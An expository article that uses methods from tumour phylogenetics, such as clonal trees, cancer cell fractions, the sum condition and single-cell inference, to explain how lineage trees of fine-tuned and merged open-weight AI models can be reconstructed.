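# Tumour phylogenetics and the reconstruction of lineage trees of fine-tuned and merged AI models

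## Trees of descent in tumours and in open-weight models

Tumour phylogenetics reconstructs a cancer's history from the DNA of its cells. The history is usually drawn as a tree, with one ancestral cell at the root and the cell populations that descended and diverged from it as branches. In the past few years, computer scientists have started to draw similar trees for artificial intelligence models. Developers publish many models with open weights, meaning anyone can download the numbers that determine a model's behaviour, alter them, and publish the result under a new name. People have done this so often that no complete record exists of which model came from which.

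Such a record can be used for safety. A developer may train a model to refuse harmful requests, but some of its descendants may stop refusing them. Finding where in the lineage this change occurred requires knowing which model descends from which.

### Reading descent from copies

A lineage tree is a diagram of descent in which every member has exactly one parent, except the root, which is the common ancestor of all the others. Children of one parent are siblings, a member with no children is a leaf, and a branch is a line of descent leading away from the root. Horwitz, Shul and Hoshen (2024) define a tree of AI models this way in *Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery*. In one of their examples, versions 1.3 and 1.4 of the image generator Stable Diffusion are siblings because the developers made both by further training version 1.2.

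Nobody needs to have watched the copying in order to draw the tree. Suppose a tumour contains four cell populations. P carries mutation 1 alone, Q carries 1 and 2, R carries 1, 2 and 3, and S carries 1 and 4. The simplest explanation is that mutation 1 arose first, in an ancestor of all four, and that mutation 2 arose later, in an ancestor of Q and R only. Mutation 3 then belongs to R's line and mutation 4 to S's. So Q and R are closer relatives of each other than either is of S, and the only evidence needed was the mutations present today. (The reasoning holds as long as each mutation arises once and is never lost, which is the infinite sites assumption.)

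### The tumour as a branching population

Tumours suit this reasoning because every cell division copies the cell's DNA, including earlier errors. The standard account of how tumours evolve is *The Clonal Evolution of Tumor Cell Populations* (1976), in which the pathologist Peter Nowell proposed that most tumours start when a change in one normal cell lets it outgrow its neighbours. That cell's descendants are genetically unstable, so new variants keep appearing. Nearly all of them die, because their metabolism works badly or the immune system destroys them. Occasionally a variant grows better than the rest, and its offspring take over until a more successful variant appears. A clone is a population of tumour cells that share a set of mutations inherited from one ancestral cell.

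Nowell had no DNA sequences. Part of the evidence that a tumour starts from a single cell came from chromosomes. In many tumours every cell had the same abnormal set, and where there were several sets, they all shared marker chromosomes that pointed to a common ancestor. Other evidence came from an enzyme whose gene is on the X chromosome. A woman who inherits two versions of that gene uses one version in some of her cells and the other in the rest, but the cells of a given tumour typically all used the same version, as expected if they descended from one cell.

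The evidence for the later steps was patchier. Nowell could cite rat sarcomas in which the geneticist Felix Mitelman had seen the cells gain an extra chromosome 7, then a 13, then a 12. But researchers had examined the chromosomes of most tumours only once. Nowell called these examinations snapshots, and the word still describes the problem well, since researchers have to reconstruct a tumour's history from a single examination at the end of it.

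According to the review *Cancer evolution*, researchers long thought that tumours evolved in a single line, without branching. They believed that each fitter clone replaced the one before, leaving cells that were all alike, until Gloria Heppner challenged that view.

Sequencing greatly increased what a snapshot can show. It reads the order of the letters in DNA, so researchers can compare a tumour with the same patient's healthy tissue and find the letters that changed in the tumour's own line. A tumour can have many of these mutations, and one lung cancer had about 50,000 single-letter changes. Most have no effect on growth. A colorectal tumour usually has three to six "driver" mutations that promote its growth and several dozen "passenger" mutations that do not. Passengers are as useful as drivers for drawing a tree, because cells copy both.

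Researchers can sequence tumour tissue in bulk, from one or several regions, or cell by cell. *Computational strategies in tumor phylogenetics* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reviews the trade-offs. Bulk sequencing mixes the DNA of many clones, which software then has to separate. Single-cell sequencing avoids this mixing but introduces other errors, such as missing one of a cell's two copies of a gene.

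Tumour phylogenetics produces a clonal tree, the lineage tree of a tumour's clones. In the leukaemia study *Clonal dynamics towards the development of venetoclax resistance in chronic lymphocytic leukemia*, each point in the tree is a clone, and each line joins a clone to its parent. The mutations that distinguish the child from its parent are marked on that line.

### How one model is made from another

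A language model is stored as a set of files containing up to billions of numbers, called weights. A developer starts with random weights and adjusts them by training on a very large body of text. This produces a base model, which continues text fluently but has not been trained to follow instructions or refuse harmful requests. Further training turns it into an instruct model, which follows instructions, and developers usually add safety training at this stage. Both base and instruct models can be parents of other models.

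Here, one model descends from another if it was made from the other's weights. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) counts a model as derived if its maker further trained, quantized or merged another model's weights. Sharing code or an architecture, the plan that fixes the number and size of a model's layers, does not count. This is sensible, because architecture is a poor guide to kinship. Horwitz and colleagues point out that the image models DINO, MAE and CLIP share an architecture but are otherwise unrelated.

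Five operations account for most of the relations between models:

- Full fine-tuning trains the whole model further, usually on a much smaller dataset, and can shift every weight by a small amount.
- Low-rank fine-tuning, or LoRA, freezes the original weights and adds to some layers a correction built from far fewer numbers.
- Quantization rounds the weights to a coarser scale so that the model takes up less memory.
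- Merging computes new weights by combining those of two or more existing models.
- Distillation trains one model's weights on another model's outputs and copies none of the other model's weights.

LoRA, a common fine-tuning method, replaces a layer's weight matrix *W* with *W* + *BA*. Suppose *W* has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, or nearly 16.8 million numbers. Then *B* has 4,096 rows and only *r* columns, and *A* has *r* rows and 4,096 columns. With *r* = 16, together they hold 131,072 numbers, less than 1% as many as *W*. Their product is as large as *W* but has rank at most *r*, meaning that every one of its rows is a combination of the same *r* rows. So a LoRA derivative differs from its parent, in each layer, by a matrix of rank at most *r*. Two siblings made with ranks *r*₁ and *r*₂ differ by a matrix of rank at most *r*₁ + *r*₂, while the difference between unrelated models almost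 never has such low rank.

Full fine-tuning leaves no such exact signature, but *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* (Horwitz, Kurer and colleagues, 2025) points out that it changes the weights only very slightly. The child also keeps mostly the same ordering of neurons as its parent, so their weights generally line up one by one. The weights of two networks trained from separate random starts need not line up, because a network's internal units can be reordered without changing what it does.

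Merging and distillation are both hard to represent in a tree. A merge has several parents, so a diagram that includes one is a lineage network. A distilled model may acquire much of another model's behaviour without being a derivative of it under the definition above. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) describes a tool that infers ancestry from weights. Distillation is outside the tool's scope because weights alone cannot reveal it.

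### Why parentage has to be inferred

Much of this copying takes place on Hugging Face, the largest public repository of models. Bin Adil and Aamir put its size at about 2.9 million repositories in July 2026. Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026), in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face*, counted 2,942,466 public model records in their own snapshot. Users created 1,145,805 of these in 2025, compared with 100,576 in 2022.

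A model on the site can have a model card, a text file that describes it, with a field called "base_model" for the parent. Despite the field's name, the parent may be an instruct model. According to Hugging Face's guide to *Model Cards*, uploaders "can specify" a parent and label the relation as a fine-tune, an adapter (typically a LoRA correction published separately), a quantized version or a merge. For a merge, they list two or more parents. But Hugging Face's *LLM Course documentation* states that cards "are not a requirement when publishing models", and the site does not verify what uploaders enter.

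People usually quote a figure of over 60% for models that document no parentage. Bin Adil and Aamir credit it to the 2025 atlas paper, though the most detailed count is in the 2024 paper on heritage recovery. In that paper, Horwitz and colleagues examined more than 800,000 models and found that about 290,000 had no card. They used a language model to read the remaining cards, and about 35% of those contained nothing useful about ancestry. In total, roughly 470,000 models, or about 60%, had no useful ancestry information. The other cards often named only the root. After checking 500 cards by hand, the team estimated that fewer than half of the informative ones identified the actual parent, which would leave at most about one model in five with its parent on record.

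Counts of declared parents give a similar result. In the atlas paper, Horwitz and colleagues report that fewer than 30% of models specify a parent. Estimates of the share of models with no card vary. The atlas paper gives over 50% in one place and over 60% in another, while Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, found cards for 67% of 1.86 million models, which leaves 33% without one. This disagreement matters less than it might seem, because a model's card may not name its parent.

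Some of the 60% of models that declare no parent have none, because their developers trained them from scratch. Reinforcement learning is among the largest task groups that Erfan and colleagues list, and many of those models are probably small agents that students trained from scratch as an exercise. The models that do declare a parent are not a random sample. Many software libraries fill in parts of the model card automatically at upload, so whether a model has a tag may depend more on which tools its maker used than on how careful the maker was.

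Erfan and colleagues found that even among 97,940 models with more than 100 downloads each, only 39% declared a training dataset. *When Model Release Meets Model Reuse* (2026), a study of model publishers and users, found that practitioners rarely trace lineage, mainly because the documentation is incomplete. The available information is scattered across Hugging Face, GitHub and academic papers.

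Sometimes a model's declared parentage is disputed, or somebody had a reason not to declare it. Bin Adil and Aamir recount two such cases. In 2024 it emerged that a project named Llama3-V was in substantial part a copy of another model, MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5. In 2025 an anonymous group published an analysis of weights which suggested that Huawei had derived its Pangu Pro MoE model from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. Huawei denied it, and no neutral party could repeat the analysis.

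In the atlas paper, Horwitz and colleagues consider the apparently simpler solution of stricter rules for uploaders. They reject it, partly because new rules would not help with the millions of models already published. They also compare it to documenting code, which is widely recommended but rarely done. They may be too pessimistic about new uploads, since a website can refuse an incomplete form. But uploaders could still type anything into a required field, and checking the entry would again mean comparing the models themselves.

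### What corresponds to what

| In a tumour | Among open-weight models |
|---|---|
| Cell population (clone) | Derivative |
| Mutation | Weight change |
| Tumour sample | Model collection |
| DNA sequencing | Measurement of weights or outputs |
| Clonal tree | Lineage tree of models |

The comparison concerns methods of inference and does not assume that derived models behave like cancers. Models do not divide on their own, and a fine-tuned model is not a diseased version of its parent.

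Jiang and colleagues divide tree-building into distance-based and character-based methods, and the distance-based ones are easier to apply to models. A distance-based method expresses the difference between each pair of populations as a single number and builds the tree from those numbers. This works for models too, because anyone can subtract one set of weights from another of the same shape. A character-based method tracks individual mutations and searches for the tree that best explains them. This is harder to do with models, because fine-tuning may slightly change millions of weights at once, and hardly any of those changes can be recognised as the same change in another model.

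The data also differ. A bulk tumour sample mixes the tumour's clones together, while each model in a collection has its own files. A tumour's early clones may have died out, but a base model is often still online with its descendants. The starting point of a tumour's tree is easier to identify, because the patient's healthy tissue shows what the DNA looked like before the tumour began. The distance between two models is the same whichever came first, so distinguishing parent from child requires other evidence.

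## Clonal trees: recovering a tumour's history from mixed samples

Bulk sequencing mixes the DNA of millions of cells, so it shows which mutations are present and roughly how common each one is, but not which occur together in the same cell. Researchers therefore have to infer the clones, their proportions and their ancestry together. (Merged AI models pose a similar unmixing problem, with parent models in place of clones.) Single-cell sequencing avoids this mixing of DNA, but Hurtado, Bouchard-Côté and Roth (2025) note in *PhyClone* that cost and technical problems have limited its use on patients' tumours, and that the field still relies heavily on bulk data.

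### From reads to cancer cell fractions

Sequencing machines usually read DNA in short stretches of a few hundred letters, taken at random from the sample's cells. Software matches each stretch, called a read, to its place in the human genome. The coverage of a position is the number of reads that include it. *PhyloWGS* (Deshwar, Vembu and colleagues, 2015) gives 30 to 50 reads, written 30× to 50×, as typical coverage for a whole tumour genome.

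Suppose 60 reads cover a position and 18 of them have a mutated letter. The variant allele frequency, the share of reads at a position that carry the mutation, is then 18/60, or 0.30. This doesn't mean that 30% of the cancer cells have the mutation. Most mutations are heterozygous, meaning that they affect only one of a cell's two copies of a chromosome, so even a mutation in every cell would appear in only half of the reads. The sample also contains healthy cells, which lower the frequency further. The share of a sample's cells that are cancerous is its purity. For a heterozygous mutation in a region with the usual two copies,

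variant allele frequency ≈ purity × cancer cell fraction / 2

With a purity of 0.8, the mutation above has a cancer cell fraction of 2 × 0.30 / 0.8 = 0.75.

Tumours often gain or lose large pieces of chromosome, and there the simple formula fails. *High grade serous ovarian carcinomas originate in the fallopian tube* gives a more general one:

*v* = *m p f* / (*p n* + 2(1 − *p*))

Here *v* is the variant allele frequency, *p* the purity and *f* the cancer cell fraction. The cancer cells have *n* copies of the region, and *m* of those copies carry the mutation in the cells that have it. The numerator is the average number of mutated copies per cell in the sample, and the denominator is the average total number of copies per cell. When *n* is 2 and *m* is 1, the formula reduces to the simple one.

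Ignoring copy number can lead to inferring clones that don't exist. For example, two mutations might both be present in every cancer cell, in a sample of purity 0.8 and a region where the cancer cells have three copies. If one mutation is on a copy that the tumour duplicated, its *m* is 2 and its frequency is 0.57. If the other is on the copy that stayed single, its frequency is 0.29. The simple formula converts these frequencies to cancer cell fractions of 1.43, which is impossible, and 0.71, which looks like a clone that makes up 71% of the cancer cells.

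The copy numbers are also estimates. If a region has 2.5 copies per cell on average, half the cells might have three copies, or a quarter might have four. The order of events matters too, because a gain can only duplicate a mutation that is already there. PhyloWGS, a program built by Deshwar and colleagues, therefore places mutations and copy-number changes in the same tree and uses their order to calculate each mutation's expected frequency.

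The measured frequency also varies by chance. If the true frequency is 0.30, 60 reads will usually give a value between 0.24 and 0.36, which at a purity of 0.8 corresponds to a cancer cell fraction between 0.6 and 0.9. Small clones are easy to miss altogether. *Computational methods and resources for the interpretation of genomic variants in cancer* cites an estimate that if a clone makes up 5% of the cells, it takes about 340× coverage to have a 99% chance of seeing a mutation in at least three reads. At 30×, the chance is about 4%.

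### Grouping mutations into clusters

Measurements of single mutations are too noisy to build a tree from, so most methods group mutations with similar cancer cell fractions and treat each group as a unit. Such groups are expected because a cell accumulates passenger mutations before it gains a driver, and when its descendants expand, the driver and all those passengers rise to the same frequency.

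Adding clusters always improves the fit, so programs choose the number of clusters by either penalising extra ones or putting a probability on each possible number. Programs can also put two separate clones in one cluster if the clones happen to be the same size. Deshwar and colleagues point out that this can't happen to mutations found in more than half of the cells. Two such mutations must occur together in at least one cell, so one clone descends from the other, and if both mutations are equally common, they are in exactly the same cells. For smaller clones, a sample from another part of the tumour often helps, since two clones are unlikely to be the same size in both places.

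### The sum condition

Turning clusters into a tree requires a rule that connects frequency with ancestry. Nearly all methods derive this rule from the infinite sites assumption, that each mutation arises once and is never lost. A genome has billions of positions, so the same one rarely mutates twice, but tumours sometimes lose mutations when they lose pieces of chromosome.

If the assumption holds, the cells form a perfect phylogeny. *Tree inference for single-cell data* (Jahn, Kuipers and Beerenwinkel, 2016) defines this as a condition on every pair of mutations. Either no cell has both, or one occurs only in cells that also have the other.

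Now take a clone and its children. Every cell with a child's mutations also has the parent's, and no cell belongs to two different children. So the cancer cell fractions of a clone's children cannot together exceed the clone's own. This is the sum condition, and it must hold in every sample. The difference is the proportion of cancer cells that belong to the parent clone itself and have no later mutations:

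clone proportion = own cancer cell fraction − sum of the children's cancer cell fractions

The proportion can be zero. In that case the clone has died out, or at least isn't in the sample, and its mutations survive only in its descendants.

For example, clusters A, B and C have cancer cell fractions of 1.0, 0.6 and 0.3 in sample 1. Three clusters can form nine different rooted trees, but A must be the root because it is the most common, and B cannot descend from C because B is more common. This leaves two trees. One is the chain A–B–C, in which B descends from A and C descends from B. The other is a fork in which B and C are both children of A, which the sum condition allows because 0.6 + 0.3 is less than 1.0.

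In sample 2, from another part of the same tumour, the fractions are 1.0, 0.2 and 0.5. The table shows the clone proportions each tree implies.

| Mutations in the clone | Sample 1, chain | Sample 1, fork | Sample 2, chain | Sample 2, fork |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A only | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| A and B | 0.3 | 0.6 | **−0.3** | 0.2 |
| A, B and C | 0.3 | – | 0.5 | – |
| A and C | – | 0.3 | – | 0.5 |

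The chain in which B comes before C would need a clone that makes up −30% of the cancer cells in sample 2, so only the fork fits both samples. Sample 2 alone would also fit a chain in which C comes before B. An ancestor's mutations are at least as common as its descendant's in every sample. B is more common than C in one sample and less common in the other, so neither can be the ancestor of the other. Deshwar and colleagues call this the crossing rule.

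### Why one sample fits many trees

With only one sample, crossing can't occur, and a chain of clusters in order of falling frequency always satisfies the sum condition. So cancer cell fractions from a single bulk sample can never prove that a tumour branched. They can prove descent if the fractions are large enough. If B and C had fractions of 0.6 and 0.5, which add up to 1.1, some cells would have to carry both, and only the chain would fit.

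The number of candidate trees grows rapidly with the number of clusters. When all the frequencies in a sample differ, the most common cluster is the root, the next has one possible parent, the one after that has two, and so on. Multiplying these choices gives at most 2 trees for three clusters, 362,880 for ten, and more than 10¹⁷ for twenty. The sum condition removes many of them, but a small clone, such as one that makes up 3% of the cancer cells, can still fit under almost any larger clone.

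Qi, Pradhan and El-Kebir (2019), in *Implications of non-uniqueness in phylogenetic deconvolution of bulk DNA samples of tumors*, counted the trees that fit the same data. For one simulated tumour with seven mutations, 297 trees fitted a single sample perfectly, six fitted five samples, and two fitted ten. They also looked at a study of 100 lung cancer patients, whose tumours had 2 to 13 clusters and 1 to 7 samples each. The number of trees that fitted a patient's data ranged from 1 to 3,280, with a median of 3, and rose when they left out one or two samples.

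A median of three trees is manageable, because a researcher can look at all three and see what they share. A program that prints only one, with no sign of the others, can mislead. Some programs also choose between the candidates by assuming that few of the tumour's clones are still alive. They select the tree with the most extinct parents, which in effect favours forks whose branches add up exactly to the parent. Deshwar and colleagues consider this risky. Nobody has established that tumours usually have few surviving clones, and measurement noise can make a chain look like a fork.

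### What other data can add

More samples help most when they come from regions with different proportions of the clones. A second sample with the same mixture as the first would make the frequency estimates more precise, but it wouldn't reverse which of B and C is more frequent.

Long reads give another kind of evidence, because some newer sequencing technologies can read stretches of DNA long enough to include two mutations. A read comes from one DNA molecule in one cell, so if a single read in the example had mutations from both B and C, some cell would have to contain both, and the fork would be wrong. This works only when the two mutations are fairly close together on the same copy of the chromosome.

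A single sequenced cell provides much more information, because all its mutations must lie on one path from the root. Qi and colleagues compared the two technologies on simulated tumours with nine mutations, adding up to five sequenced cells or up to five pairs of mutations seen on the same read. Both reduced the number of trees that fitted the data, but the cells reduced it more. The effects were largest with few bulk samples. The researchers assumed that the extra data had no errors, which is generous for single cells.

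### Single cells and allele dropout

A single cell has too little DNA to sequence directly, so laboratories first copy it many times. Sometimes this process fails to copy one of the cell's two versions of a position, an error called allele dropout. If the missing version carries the mutation, the cell appears not to have it. The data can also contain false positives, which are mutations that aren't in the cell, and some positions have no usable data.

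Jahn and colleagues analysed an early data set of 58 cells from a patient with a blood cancer. Researchers had estimated its dropout rate at 43% and its false-positive rate at about 6 in a million. Even among the 18 mutations chosen for the analysis, 45% of the entries were missing. With errors like these, the recorded mutations almost never fit a perfect phylogeny, so a program that required one would find no tree.

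Jahn and colleagues' program, SCITE, instead calculates how probable the observed data would be if a given tree were true. It takes a table with a row for each mutation and a column for each cell, compares every entry with what the tree predicts, and multiplies the probabilities of the matches and errors. Suppose the data miss a true mutation 40% of the time and show a false one once in 100,000 times. In the example above, a cell that appears to have C but not B fits the fork. It also fits the chain if B dropped out, so one such cell favours the fork by a factor of only 2.5, and five favour it by almost 100. A single cell that appears to have both B and C favours the chain by a factor of about 60,000, because under the fork one of the two mutations must be a false positive.

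SCITE can't try every tree, because 18 mutations have about 5 × 10²¹ possible trees. It starts with one tree, makes random changes, and tends to keep those that improve the fit. For the blood cancer, the best tree was nearly a chain, with one split near the bottom. Many cells fitted equally well at several neighbouring points on it, which is unsurprising with so much data missing.

The results may also depend on the error rates that a user enters. As a precaution, *Clonal evolution of acute myeloid leukemia revealed by high-throughput single-cell genomics* ran SCITE on each patient's data with four combinations of settings, which differed in how they treated missing data and in whether SCITE estimated the dropout rate itself. Another option is to combine single-cell and bulk data. *Integrative inference of subclonal tumour evolution from single-cell and bulk sequencing data* introduces B-SCITE,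 a program that scores each tree on how well it fits both. The single cells show which mutations occur together, and the bulk sample gives better estimates of how common the mutations are.

### What the programs optimise

In bulk data, too, noise often makes the observed frequencies break the sum condition slightly, even for the true tree. A program therefore has to adjust the frequencies until they satisfy the condition, and judge each tree by how large an adjustment it needs. Schmidt, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *Fast tumor phylogeny regression via tree-structured dual dynamic programming*, describe the fastest current programs as first proposing a tree and then finding the adjusted frequencies that fit it best.

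| Family | Programs | Data | What the program looks for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combinatorial | AncesTree, fastBE | Bulk | The tree with the smallest total difference between observed and adjusted frequencies |
| Bayesian | PhyloWGS, PhyClone | Bulk | A collection of trees, in which more probable trees appear more often |
| Single-cell | SCITE | Single cells | The tree that makes the observed table of cells and mutations most probable, or a collection of probable trees |

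AncesTree first draws an arrow from each mutation to every other mutation that is no more common in any sample. Only these arrows can join a parent to a child, so AncesTree searches only trees made from them. Finding one that also satisfies the sum condition is still NP-complete, which means no known method is fast on every large case. FastBE also minimises the absolute differences between observed and adjusted frequencies, but it scores each tree much faster.

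A simple difference between frequencies doesn't reflect how many reads each frequency is based on. Three reads out of ten and 300 out of 1,000 both give 0.3, but the second is far more reliable. Schmidt and colleagues tested how much this matters on 40 simulated tumours with only 20× coverage. They compared Orchard, which uses squared differences between frequencies, with a sped-up version of Sapling, which uses the read counts directly. With 50 mutations and 50 samples, Sapling had an average F1 score of 0.90 and Orchard 0.84, where 1 means the program found all the true relationships and no false ones. The two programs also search for trees differently, so the read counts may not explain the whole gap.

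Schmidt and colleagues took data from a human colorectal tumour grown in mice and thinned it to 20× coverage. The programs produced substantially different trees from this data. Sapling put a mutation in the gene KDR on the trunk, the part of the tree before any branching, while Orchard put one in CNR1 there. Both trees placed both mutations fairly early, so the programs agreed more about which mutations were early than about which came first.

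Bayesian programs combine how well a tree explains the read counts with a prior, which is how plausible the tree was before anyone looked at the data. They move from tree to tree at random, visiting the more probable ones more often, and return a sample of the trees they visited. If B descends from A in 95% of the sample, a user will probably take that as strong support. PhyClone can also merge initial clusters as it builds the tree and set aside mutations that don't fit, for instance because some cells have lost them.

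Qi and colleagues tested whether such samples include all the trees they should. They gave PhyloWGS exact frequencies from simulated tumours for which they already had a list of every valid tree. For the tumour with seven mutations, PhyloWGS found 67 of the 297 trees that fitted a single tumour sample. With five tumour samples, it repeatedly returned only one of the six valid trees. The prior may explain part of this, since it doesn't treat all trees as equally plausible, and a Bayesian might accept that. But the data fitted the other five trees equally well, so the complete agreement among the sampled trees came from the program. A user with a real tumour could not have told from this output that other trees were valid.

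### How accurate the trees are

Nobody knows the true tree of most real tumours, so researchers mainly test their methods on simulated ones. Tomlinson and Oesper (2019), in *Parameter, noise, and tree topology effects in tumor phylogeny inference*, simulated 10,000 data sets for each setting. They grew each tree by attaching every new mutation to a random existing clone, gave the clones random proportions, and drew reads with realistic noise. The standard setting was ten clones, five samples and 60× coverage. They then looked for trees that satisfied the sum condition exactly.

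In the standard setting, only 14% of the data sets had any such tree, compared with 47% at 200× coverage. Where trees existed, they contained on average 64% fewer ancestral errors than random trees. Histories with many short branches were easier to recover than long chains. Tomlinson and Oesper suggest that this is because every clone in a chain may be almost as common as its parent, so a little noise can reverse their order. In a fork, at most one child can be nearly as common as the parent.

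Tomlinson and Oesper's result on the number of samples seems to contradict Qi and colleagues' result, but the two teams simulated samples in opposite ways. With 15 samples, just 103 of Tomlinson and Oesper's 10,000 data sets had a valid tree. They assumed a thoroughly mixed tumour, so every sample had the same expected proportions. Each extra sample therefore mostly added another chance for noise to break the condition. Qi and colleagues divided the clones among the samples and added no noise, which makes extra samples as informative as possible. Real tumours are somewhere in between. Even in Tomlinson and Oesper's simulations, extra samples made the trees more accurate whenever a valid tree existed.

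The obvious remedy is to relax the condition slightly. When Tomlinson and Oesper let the children's combined variant allele frequency exceed the parent's by up to 0.05, the share of data sets with a valid tree rose from 14% to 64%. But the average number of valid trees also rose, from about 2,000 to 69,000, which makes it harder to choose among them.

They also analysed 11 real patients, three with leukaemia and eight with kidney cancer. The data satisfied the strict condition for only two patients, both with leukaemia, and only at 100,000× coverage. For these two patients, the relaxed method recovered the same trees from ordinary 40× data. This is encouraging, though both tumours had only four or five clones.

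The largest comparison of programs is the DREAM challenge, an open competition that Salcedo, Tarabichi and colleagues (2024) report in *Crowd-sourced benchmarking of single-sample tumor subclonal reconstruction*. The organisers ran 31 submitted algorithms on 51 simulated tumours, most of them modelled on real ones, with a single bulk sample per tumour. Teams received the mutations and copy-number estimates but nothing about the tumour's history. Seven tasks covered each stage of the inference, from estimating purity to building trees, for a total of 12,061 runs.

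No algorithm was best at every task. The choice of algorithm explained 19–35% of the variation in scores, depending on the task, while differences between the tumours explained only about 15%. Two published trees may therefore differ because the research groups used different software.

The programs did well on the simplest question about ancestry, whether a mutation is in all the cancer cells or only some. Of the 20 algorithms that Salcedo and colleagues assessed on this question, 14 had a median sensitivity and specificity above 80%. Only seven built trees, and their accuracy varied widely. The trees were most reliable near the root, and when they gave a mutation the wrong parent, it was usually a close relative of the right one.

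Some of the errors arose before tree-building. The software that estimated copy numbers completely missed 25 of the 48 gains present in only some of the cancer cells. Coverage also mattered, and Salcedo and colleagues recommend at least 32 reads for each copy of a chromosome in the cancer cells. For a tumour with two copies of each chromosome and a purity of 0.8, that means at least 80× coverage, well above the 30× to 50× that Deshwar and colleagues called typical.

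In *Integrative benchmarking and automation of clonal reconstruction of somatic mutations*, Masliakova, Lefever and Vandesompele (2026) ran five existing programs on the same 51 tumours to see which was best at finding trunk mutations, the ones shared by all cancer cells. They chose QuantumClone, which missed some of these mutations but rarely included a wrong one, and built their own software on it. QuantumClone doesn't draw trees. For some medical purposes, such as checking a patient's blood for traces of remaining cancer, the trunk mutations matter most, so it makes sense to skip drawing the tree, which is less reliable.

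Hurtado and colleagues tested their program, PhyClone, against five others. On simulated tumours, none of the others did significantly better at recovering which mutations were ancestral to which, though an independent comparison would be more convincing. With all six programs, accuracy fell as the number of clones grew relative to the number of samples, and the researchers advise against expecting to resolve many more clones than there are samples. In the lung cancer study, no patient had more than seven samples, while some tumours had as many as 13 clusters.

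## What tumour trees have shown, and where the tree assumption fails

Even a tree that is reliable only near its root can reveal things that a list of mutations can't. For example, if a kidney tumour has one mutation in the gene VHL and three in SETD2, a tree can show whether the VHL mutation came first, and whether SETD2 mutated three times in one line of cells or once in each of three lines.

### Trunk and branches in kidney cancer

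Gerlinger, Rowan and colleagues (2012), in *Intratumor Heterogeneity and Branched Evolution Revealed by Multiregion Sequencing*, studied four patients with advanced kidney cancer in a trial of the drug everolimus. For two of the patients, they sampled many parts of the cancer and sequenced the exome, the small part of the genome that codes for proteins. The first patient's 12 usable samples came from the primary (original) tumour in the kidney and from two metastases, tumours formed by cancer cells that had spread.

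Of this patient's 128 mutations, 40 were in every sample, 59 were in several and 29 were in only one. An average biopsy contained 70, or about 55%. The others might have been present but too rare to detect, so the team sequenced two regions again at more than 250× coverage. They found only two mutations that they had seen elsewhere in the tumour but missed in these regions the first time.

The tree had two main branches, one leading to the metastases and the other to most of the primary tumour. VHL was the only known kidney cancer driver with a mutation on the trunk. The review *Dissecting cancer evolution at the macro-heterogeneity and micro-heterogeneity scale* describes the same pattern in a later set of ten kidney tumours. All ten had lost both working copies of VHL on the trunk, while mutations in most other drivers were on branches.

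A mutation on the trunk didn't necessarily start the tumour. The trunk also includes the common ancestor's passenger mutations, and the tree doesn't show the order in which the 40 trunk mutations occurred. The evidence that VHL mutations are an early cause is that they are on the trunk in one patient after another, whereas passenger mutations should differ between patients.

A tree can also rule out a possible cause of divergence. The tumour's two branches already existed in biopsies from before treatment, so everolimus did not make them diverge. After treatment, the primary tumour still had 67 of the 71 mutations found in its early biopsy, and the chest-wall metastasis still had 64 of the 66 found in its early biopsy.

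The branches also mattered for treatment and prognosis. Most of the primary tumour had a mutation that permanently switched on mTOR, the protein that everolimus blocks, but one region, R4, did not. A gene-activity test that doctors might use for prognosis indicated a good outlook for R4 and the metastases but a poor one for the rest of the primary tumour. Gerlinger and colleagues recommend looking for drug targets on the trunk, because a drug aimed at a branch mutation would miss the cells on other branches.

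### The same gene on separate branches

In the first patient, the metastases had one SETD2 mutation, most of the primary tumour had another, and region R4 had a third. This is parallel evolution, in which separate branches acquire changes in the same gene. Every region had already lost one copy of SETD2 through a deletion on the trunk, so a single further mutation could disable the gene. Staining confirmed that cancer cells had less of the chemical mark that the SETD2 protein normally makes. The second patient's tumour had two separate mutations in SETD2 and two in another gene, PTEN.

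Parallel evolution is better evidence of selection than a mutation's place on the trunk, because one gene out of about 20,000 is unlikely to mutate three times by chance. But some parts of the genome mutate unusually easily. In *Biallelic mutations in cancer genomes reveal local mutational determinants* (2022), Demeulemeester, Dentro and colleagues found that one position near the gene RPL18A is mutated in 12% of melanomas, sometimes on both copies of the chromosome. They found no effect of such double mutations on the activity of the affected genes. A likelier explanation than selection is that a protein attached to the DNA there makes it more vulnerable to ultraviolet light. The SETD2 mutations, by contrast, were at different positions and of different types, and all reduced the gene's function. This pattern suggests selection, though it doesn't explain how losing SETD2 helps a kidney tumour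 grow.

The lung cancer project TRACERx looked for such patterns in many more patients. In *The evolution of lung cancer and impact of subclonal selection in TRACERx*, Frankell, Dietzen and colleagues (2023) sequenced 1,644 regions from 421 patients and built trees for 401 tumours. Parallel driver mutations were rare, with six cases across four genes, but parallel gains and losses of chromosome pieces were more common. For example, separate branches had gained copies of the gene MYC in 14 cases and lost copies of PTEN in ten.

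Genome doubling, in which a cell duplicates all its chromosomes at once, had happened in 307 of the 401 tumours. In 39 of those, it had happened separately on more than one branch. In 24 of the 39, every region had doubled the same number of times, so anyone comparing the regions would have wrongly concluded that they had inherited the doubling from a common ancestor.

Frankell and colleagues inferred when genome doubling occurred by counting copies of the mutations on each branch. If a mutation found only on one branch is present in two copies, the doubling probably happened after the mutation, and so after that branch separated from the others. A trait that every descendant shares therefore need not come from their common ancestor.

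### What position on the tree says about causes

A doubling's position in the tree was also related to how patients fared. After surgery, patients whose tumours had a doubling on a branch relapsed or died at 1.63 times the rate of patients whose tumours had none. For patients with a doubling on the trunk alone, the rate was 1.04 times as high, which is practically no difference. A list of which tumours had doubled wouldn't have shown this, because whether a tumour had any doubling didn't predict the outcome.

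Doubling no longer predicted relapse significantly when Frankell and colleagues put it into a statistical model with the patient's age, the stage of the cancer and other measures of the tumour's evolution, so its link with relapse does not show that late doublings cause it. The size of the clones at the tips of the tree was a significant predictor in the same model. Patients with larger clones there relapsed or died at 1.53 times the rate of the others.

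They measured only the tips because a clone further up the tree may have spread widely for either of two reasons. It may have had an advantage of its own, or one of its descendants may have had the advantage and carried the older mutations along as it grew. The tree looks the same in both cases. A tip clone has no known descendant that could explain its spread, but it may still have several mutations, and the tree doesn't show which of them helped.

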